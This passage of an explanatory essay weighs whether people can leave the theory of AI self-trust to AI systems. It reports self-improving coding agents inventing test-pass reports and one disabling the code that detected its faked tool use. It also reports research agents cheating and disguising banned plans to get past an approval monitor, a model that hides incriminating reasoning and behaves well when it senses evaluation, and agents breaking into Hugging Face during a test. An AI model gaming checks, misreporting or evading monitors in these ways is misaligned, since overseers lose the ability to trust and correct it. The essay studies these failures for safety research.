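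4. The system tests the new agent on programming problems, and archives it if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems on the SWE-bench test, compared with 20 per cent for the original. On another test, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. When the researchers stopped the agents from improving the part that made the changes, progress soon tailed off. The archive also mattered, because twice on the way to the best SWE-bench agent, a new version did worse than its parent but a later descendant outperformed them both.

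None of this ran into the Löbian obstacle, because the system never tried to prove anything about its successors. Steinhardt and Sinick had suspected that real AI systems would look more like this than like agent A1. The system was also slow, with one run on SWE-bench taking about two weeks. At that rate, a billion rounds would take roughly 480,000 years. Later systems will be faster, but Sinick reasonably asked why an AI would need so many changes.

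The tests could be cheated, as exams can. The language model sometimes wrote out a command it had never run, followed by a made-up report that all the tests had passed. Zhang and colleagues had the system try to fix this fault. They put markers in the record whenever an agent really used a tool, so that a hidden checking program could catch markers the model had imitated.

Despite instructions not to change the markers, one agent removed the code that recorded them and got a perfect score after only two modifications. The model could still invent tool use, but the checking program could no longer detect it. Another agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. Cheating was more common when the agents could see how the checking program worked.

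The agent disabled part of the system for detecting its faults, which is a minor version of the failure that repair can't easily fix. The researchers caught it by reading the code. They could do so because the agent had changed a few lines of readable Python and couldn't alter their judgement of what counted as success.

### Scaffolding and weights

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites only its *scaffolding*, the program code around a language model that controls when the model uses tools and how it organises its work. It never changes the model's *weights*, the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how the model responds. It is therefore more like the forecaster with the new computer than like a person editing her neurons, because its equipment improves while the model using it stays the same.

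Zhang and colleagues left retraining the model for future work, mainly because of the cost. Researchers often change a model's weights by training it further, but they choose only the examples or rewards, and an algorithm calculates the adjustments. Nobody can yet read most of the weights and say what they do, and access to its own weights would help a language model no more than a map of her own neurons would help a person. By Yudkowsky's definition, then, even today's self-improving systems hardly count as self-rewriting, because the part they edit deliberately is not the part that does most of the thinking.

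More recent systems let agents change more of their own scaffolding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets agents rewrite both the code that does the task and the procedure by which they make improvements. The agents gave themselves a long-term memory and a way to track which changes had worked. These improvements carried over to new subjects. Agents that had practised reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots were asked to write a program for marking answers to mathematical olympiad problems. After 50 rounds, their typical score was 0.63, while agents without the practice typically scored 0.

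When the researchers then transferred only part of each practised agent, nearly all the benefit came from the part that makes improvements, and little from the part that does the task. The original agents scored 0 partly because their answers were in the wrong format, so some of the early progress was less impressive than it looks. Even so, these programs became better at improving programs, which brings them closer to the machines that Yudkowsky had in mind.

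But in the main experiments, the agents still couldn't change the model's weights, the tests or the rule for choosing parents. The researchers kept these fixed partly for safety. They say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement, and they warn that systems like theirs may eventually change much faster than people can audit them.

This arrangement is common. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes related systems such as Gödel Agent, which alters its own code while running, and Live-SWE-Agent, which improves its tools during a task. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) notes that current methods modify part of a system and keep some surrounding framework fixed. That framework does the job that other people do for a human successor, so we can learn little from these systems about what would happen without it.

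### Do faults get repaired?

The long-run figure of 91 per cent depended on a tenth of the faulty systems being repaired at each step. Experiments suggest that such repair doesn't happen by itself. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) followed agents that learned by storing memories of past tasks. Although all the tasks were harmless, attempts to get the agents to misbehave soon succeeded much more often. No model returned to its original level of safety, and in runs of more than 800 steps safety kept declining.

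*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a repair is available. In one example, a program checks that a user has permission before every protected action. To save time, a language model rewrites it to remember the answer and check again only when the user's access token changes. The new program is faster and passes every test. Then the service introduces delegated permissions, which somebody else can withdraw without changing the token. The new program keeps acting for users who have lost permission, while the original would have stopped.

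The researchers ran 48 such histories using parts of existing systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. In 22 of them, an unsafe program was still in use at the end, although each of those archives contained a correct program. The system ranked programs by their scores on the old tests, where the unsafe one had done very well. When the researchers updated the scores, all 48 histories ended with programs that passed the current tests. On a further set of tests written independently, 43 of these programs were fully correct and three were unsafe.

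A system can also keep using a program after finding it unsafe. In another experiment, the researchers started from programs they knew to be unsafe and asked a language model for two replacements in each trial. In 14 of 84 trials, both replacements also failed. A common rule is to keep the current program unless a better one is found, so the unsafe program stayed in use in all 14. Going back to the original program made all 14 safe. Going back wouldn't always work, because a change in the safety rules can make every earlier version unsafe too. The system then has to stop until someone finds a program that passes.

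These were narrow tasks with clear rules about who had permission to do what. Still, they show that a machine can have an advantage over a person, because its makers can store a working version and restore it exactly. Physicists couldn't have gone back to Thomson if Rutherford had turned out badly. The advantage helps little if the makers check the stored version against outdated conditions, or if they have no rule for what to do when every candidate fails.

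It is worth even less if the system can change the tests. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes how this could happen without any cheating. Some systems use an AI evaluator to choose between new versions, and then revise the evaluator using the versions it chose. If the evaluator has a blind spot, each round may reinforce it. A university department has a similar problem if its professors hire only people they admire, and those people then choose the next hires.

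One way to avoid this is to put the checker where the system can't edit it. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), an agent that proves mathematical theorems can rewrite its tools, its methods and the code that produces its proofs. The agent can't change Lean, the program that checks its formal proofs and alone determines whether a theorem counts as solved. So however much the agent changes, it can't get credit for a bad proof by claiming it is good.

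This works because mathematicians know exactly what a correct proof is and can leave the checking to a fairly simple program. Doing the same for honesty or concern for other people would be much harder. Nobody has a checker like Lean for whether a successor still has qualities like these, so people have to judge for themselves while they can still act on the answer.

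## Does the human precedent support leaving the theory to AI?

Some people conclude from the human precedent that nobody will ever need a formal theory of self-trust. Others conclude that somebody will eventually need one, but that capable AI systems can work it out first. This second view, deferral, relies less on practical trust, which only has to suffice until the theory is needed. But it relies much more on the AI, which has to develop the theory by then.

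If nobody will ever need the theory, practical trust has to be good enough at every handover, even late in a long line of AI systems that each build the next. Small risks add up over such a line unless somebody keeps repairing the failures. So the first conclusion depends heavily on AI systems resembling people in the respects that matter.

Deferral needs only the first few handovers to go well without a theory, but it also needs all of these claims to be true:

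1. An AI system that can do the research arrives before the handovers that require the theory.
2. People can rely on that system to do the research honestly and carefully.
3. The research succeeds.
4. People can tell that it has succeeded.

The human precedent is mainly relevant to the second claim. Supervisors rely on doctoral students without a theory of trust, so perhaps people can rely on an AI researcher in the same way. But the precedent gives no reason to expect the research to produce such a theory, because people have trusted each other without needing one. Those who have tried to develop one, from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff to Demski and colleagues, have only partial results.

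The two conclusions are also in tension, because the better people manage without a theory, the less reason they have to ask anyone for one. Still, someone can consistently think that the theory is probably unnecessary and that AI could supply it if it turns out to be needed. Sinick held roughly this position in 2013.

### Sinick's limited AI

In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Sinick suggested that developers could restrict how far an AI may modify itself, and have that restricted AI solve the problem of keeping goals stable through many small changes. If developers couldn't build a superhuman AI under such restrictions, they could build a subhuman one and work with it to design a less restricted successor.

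These proposals differ in whether people can check the AI's work. A superhuman AI might give people an answer they can't follow, which they would have to accept on trust or reject. With a subhuman assistant, people stay in charge of the research and can check what it contributes, much as a supervisor checks a student's early work. But an assistant with worse judgement than theirs may not help where they are stuck.

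The doubts Fallenstein raised about human-like reasoning in her exchange with Steinhardt also apply to Sinick's view. She could more easily imagine safe reasoning that resembled neither human thought nor logic, or that was close to ordinary logic but escaped Löb's theorem, than safe human-like reasoning. But someone would have to find it, and she argued that AI developers are unlikely to do so automatically unless almost every non-human kind of reasoning is easy to make safe.

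This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the theory will never matter. It is weaker against deferral, because Sinick could say that the limited AI will do the looking. But people would then have to rely on that AI's reasoning before anyone has the theory. Sinick's best answer is that an AI that can't modify itself doesn't need to be nearly as reliable as one that modifies itself a billion times. This holds as long as the AI only gives people results to check. If people build its successor on a theory they don't understand, restricting the first AI no longer protects them.

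### From people to AI, then from AI to AI

Parents, teachers and founders have all had human successors. Even the worst of them got tired, could be in only one place at a time, and had motives that other people could guess at by imagining themselves in the same position. Foley's argument from similarity is weakest when people hand decisions to an AI system, because they can't count on any of this being true of it.

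Later handovers, from one AI system to the next, look more like human ones because a model may have much the same design and training as the model that helped to build it. But these handovers could also become very frequent, so the human precedent fits their number and speed badly. Similarity can also do harm, since a system with a fault may not recognize the same fault in its successor.

Demski, who works on tiling, can imagine researchers completely solving the problem of when one AI should trust another without learning much about when people should trust an AI. The existing theorems suit agents with fully specified values, while people are often unsure of their own. This makes it awkward to leave the theory to AI, because the theory might cover only handovers from one AI to another, and people would already have handed over to the first AI without it.

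The gap between people and AI may well be narrower than it looks, because developers now train AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing, which includes people deciding whom to believe, admitting mistakes and asking for second opinions. The systems may have learned human ways of trusting from it. Daniel Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, thought that if AI systems could learn to reason from human examples and feedback, formal work like MIRI's would have little to add.

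This argument supports leaving the theory to AI more than it supports the claim that nobody will ever need the theory. If an emulated Steinhardt couldn't safely make a billion changes to himself, a system that had only learned from human writing presumably couldn't either. But deferral only requires the system to be about as trustworthy as a good human researcher for long enough to do the work.

*How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* describes how developers could use this resemblance by creating a varied population of AI simulations of Yudkowsky, which would probably go wrong in slightly different ways, and having them find and fix one another's faults. Its author doesn't know whether the simulations could do this. It depends on their faults really being different, which is doubtful if they are all versions of one model. A simulation might also do six-month tasks faithfully while planning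 to defect once it had the job of creating the next successor. The author thinks developers might be able to detect such a plan. If they couldn't, the simulation's good record would mislead them about the task for which they most needed to trust it.

### What AI researchers can do so far

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents the job of correcting faults in other models. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic. There were ten faults, including deception and a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. For each one, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

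1. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposed a way of training the fault out of a small model.
2. A separate program checked the agent's code against the rules.
3. The agent trained the small model for about half an hour.
4. An evaluator scored the trained model on several tests whose questions the agent had never seen, and the agent tried again.

For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on another test that the agents hadn't been told about. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers proposed rival methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while each of the agents' winning methods was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a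 direct contest.

In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training examples for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Opus 4.8. The best result scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The early version had already had some training of this kind, so not all of the 65 per cent is due to Sonnet 5. Still, an AI system did improve the behaviour of a stronger one. Sonnet 5 didn't have to judge whether its successor was trustworthy, because people had chosen the faults and the audit supplied the scores.

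The researchers confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and in eight it tried to disguise a banned plan to get it past the program that approved its code. None of these attempts became a winning method. The approval program ran on Opus 4.8, which also made the final decision about which suspected cases were cheating. If Opus 4.8 tends to miss certain kinds of cheating, the true figure is higher.

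Agents did much worse when nobody could give them a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling language models' personas, and the other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is getting a different kind of data. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and extra computing power for experiments. One of each original paper's authors then graded the agent's paper. The grades were two and one out of six, both clear rejections.

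The agents handled the engineering well, debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments without help, but their judgement was poor. One planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to an approach after five. AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts weren't good enough, and the agents mostly added caveats to their existing findings instead of rethinking the research.

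The second agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap", and the agent's own reviewer had raised the same complaint. This mistake would be especially harmful in work on self-trust. An AI that reasoned this way about the Löbian obstacle might report, after half a dozen failed constructions, that a reasoner can never trust itself.

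Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to misrepresent results. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, so they seem to have been fairly honest but poor at research. This is thin evidence about AI research in general, because there were only two papers and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Repeating one experiment with another company's model gave much the same result. The researchers plan further tests with newer models, and the weakness at research may not last.

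A formal theory of self-trust would need both correct proofs and definitions that capture what people mean by trust. Software can check the proofs, so it would reject an AI's proof of a false theorem, but no software can check whether the definitions are right. An AI could give a correct proof about an agent that nobody should build, as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did with their first construction. Demski similarly says of his own project that he has set out a number of goals that people can approach as mathematics problems, but that new theorems about trust need new ideas, which take philosophical skill.

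*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that AIs doing alignment research could produce convincing but disastrously misleading safety assessments even if none of them was trying to deceive anyone. Much alignment research has no clear standard of success, and people supervise such work badly. Someone who responded to *Can we safely automate alignment research?* thought the problem might be permanent. Developers can measure an AI's capabilities by how much money it earns, for example, and can usually try again if a project fails. But they have only their own fallible judgement to tell whether an AI is aligned, and they may not get a second chance if alignment fails.

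### How present systems compare with human successors

People's trust in successors has worked best under certain conditions, which AI systems meet unevenly.

| Condition | Human successors | Present AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Track record | Often years of work by the same person | Much shorter for each new model; strong on scored tasks, weak on open-ended research |
| Shared nature | Similar brains, needs and lifespans | Learned from human writing, but built and run very differently |
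| Independent checks | Colleagues, rivals, courts and strangers | People who struggle to keep up, and AI reviewers that may share the system's faults |
| Power to remove | Usually available, but Germany lost it after 1933 | Available while developers notice the problem and are willing to stop |
| Reversibility | People can replace office-holders and correct theories, often slowly | Developers can restore an old model, but not undo what the new one has done |

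A track record is useful only if a system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the new model as better aligned than its predecessor and better at staying within its authorised scope. But the publication Transformer reports that Astra is remarkably aware of when people are evaluating it, so it may be behaving well in order to pass. A supervisor has the same difficulty with a student who is careful only when watched, though students usually can't tell as reliably when someone is watching.

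According to OpenAI, Astra is also much harder to monitor than earlier models, and can hide incriminating information by manipulating the reasoning that people see. That weakens the independent checks. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's main bottleneck is now human code review. The company can let the code wait for human reviewers, or have AI systems do more of the reviewing and then decide how far to trust those systems.

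People still have the power to stop these systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some of its training, including work on Astra and later versions, while it strengthened its controls. Few founders have been able to halt a successor's development. But OpenAI paused the training after the break-in, so the pause could only prevent another one.

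These conditions support using AI systems for research that people can check and discard. They give much less support to letting an AI decide whether its own successor deserves trust if nobody can overrule the decision. No student or official has ever had quite that authority, and Hitler's Germany shows how dangerous a successor who comes close to it can be.

### Deferring because the alternatives are worse

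Some researchers expect people to leave much more than this theory to AI, whether or not the human precedent supports it. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research considers having AI systems do virtually all the work of developing more capable and better aligned successors, as well as managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. He thinks that avoiding such deferral will become less and less competitive as AI improves, and that people will eventually be unable to control sufficiently capable systems.

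Greenblatt also discusses partial deference, in which people might leave some tasks entirely to AI systems while keeping control of others. He expects this to matter well before anyone defers completely. For a theory of self-trust, AI systems could search for proofs while people choose the definitions. Sinick's subhuman assistant would fit this arrangement.

*Types of Handoff to AIs* also distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. A government could trust an AI's advice completely and still make the decisions itself. In the comments, Greenblatt says it may well be a good idea to hand over trust even when there is a serious chance that the AI systems are scheming, because the alternatives could be worse. Similarly, a patient who can reach only one surgeon has a reason to accept the operation, but his lack of options doesn't make the surgeon any better.

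How bad the alternatives are depends partly on how much time people have. *Diagram early handoff improve conceptual reasoning* describes a hypothetical responsible company whose rival is three months from a runaway improvement in AI software. To build powerful systems safely before then, the company might need 25 to 125 years' worth of progress in machine learning, philosophy and other subjects. Its AI systems will achieve much less if they must keep waiting for people to understand their work, so an early handover could reduce the total risk.

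The arithmetic is right, but the case assumes that AI reasons about concepts at least as well as people do, and this kind of reasoning is where the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study were weakest. It also gives up the fourth claim that deferral needs. Nobody could check a century of philosophy in three months, so the company would be relying on work it could not judge. If the rival slowed down, much of the case for doing this would disappear.

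Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, considers a more gradual approach in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). His subtitle summarizes his view: "we have a real shot; there are a lot of ways we can fail." He thinks experimental research is easier to evaluate, and therefore easier to automate. Success there could help people with the harder conceptual problems. This is probably the best form of deferral, because each stage gives people a record to examine before the next. But it shares a weakness with all training by stages, since good experimental work is only indirect evidence of good conceptual work, and a theory of self-trust is mostly conceptual.

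### Handing over to AI systems whose values change

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that think carefully about ethics and change their values when they find good reasons to. The essay, *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, is a guest post for Forethought, a research organisation. By contrast, most people who worry about AI successors want them to keep the goals they start with.

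The essay doesn't recommend doing this yet. It sets six conditions:

- Strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming.
- Real ability in philosophy, which professional philosophers might help to assess.
- Willingness to go on revising their values.
- Stable preferences that change only for good reasons.
- Enough intelligence for the decisions in question.
- A record of good decisions where less is at stake, such as running a company.

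Bentham's Bulldog points out that people already leave the future to generations whose values will differ from theirs, and that most would oppose a scheme to prevent this. Values will drift over long periods unless somebody locks them in, and almost any past society would have locked in something terrible. The essay argues that since drift will happen anyway, it would be better for careful reflection to guide it than for the most easily spread values to become dominant.

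Norway's parliament improved the country's constitution by going against the founders' wishes, which seriously challenges the idea that a trustworthy successor never changes its goals. But future generations are a weak precedent for handing power to AI. They take over because their elders die, which nobody can choose to prevent, whereas people can decide not to hand power to a machine. Elders also spend years raising the next generation before it takes over.

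They would also need some way to tell reflection from corruption. If an AI reached a surprising moral conclusion, Bentham's Bulldog would have people ask it whether the conclusion was objectively true, once they had good evidence of its skill in philosophy. Human philosophers could supply some of that evidence, but only about arguments they could follow, and Bentham's Bulldog wants to hand over to systems that will surpass them. For arguments humans couldn't follow, people would rely on the AI to vouch for itself, which is what Alston found unsatisfying about the crystal ball.

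The essay compares human supervision of such an AI to letting a beginner veto the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The beginner would certainly make Carlsen play worse. But the reason to leave Carlsen alone is his long record of winning, and anyone who knows the rules can see who won a game of chess. Nobody can check the result of a moral decision in the same way.

Under the essay's proposal, any early handover should be reversible, perhaps through a legal process like a constitutional convention. People would have to be able to use that process even if the AI had come to disagree with it. The proposal also requires alignment to come first, so it assumes an answer to much of the question that deferral would leave to AI. If anything, it makes the theory harder to produce, because the theory would have to distinguish good changes of values from bad ones instead of ruling out all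 change.

### Should people work on the theory now?

In 2013, Sinick expected other people to take up AI safety when advanced AI was closer. He asked his opponents whether the creators of the first search engines or online bookshops would have been justified in thinking that nobody else would build one. He believed there was strong evidence that advanced AI wouldn't arrive within 20 years, which would leave plenty of time. One participant asked how people would know when to start, and what would happen if the leading designs turned out to be incompatible with stable self-modification.

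Sinick was right that many more people would work on AI safety, but hardly any of them chose this problem. Demski wrote in his appeal for collaborators that he was the only person he knew of who had worked on tiling and was still doing so. The newcomers may have decided, as Sinick did, that other work was more useful. Demski thinks part of the reason is that people expect advanced AI to arrive before such theoretical research can produce useful results.

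He calls tiling perhaps the best-motivated approach in theoretical AI safety, since it directly addresses how people can be justified in trusting an AI. His argument applies even if AI systems aren't allowed to modify themselves. If a system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, the people in charge of it are effectively working against it and have to make sure it never gets that chance. They would be much safer with constraints that the system would choose to keep.

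Demski also concedes that the results have a long way to go before they offer advice that isn't obvious. This favours deferral, because a handful of people may not finish in time without help from AI. But their work could be useful even if they don't finish. Tao found the mistake in Nelson's proof quickly because he already understood the theorem Nelson was relying on. If an AI produces a theory of self-trust, people will need someone who knows the subject well enough to find the step that fails.
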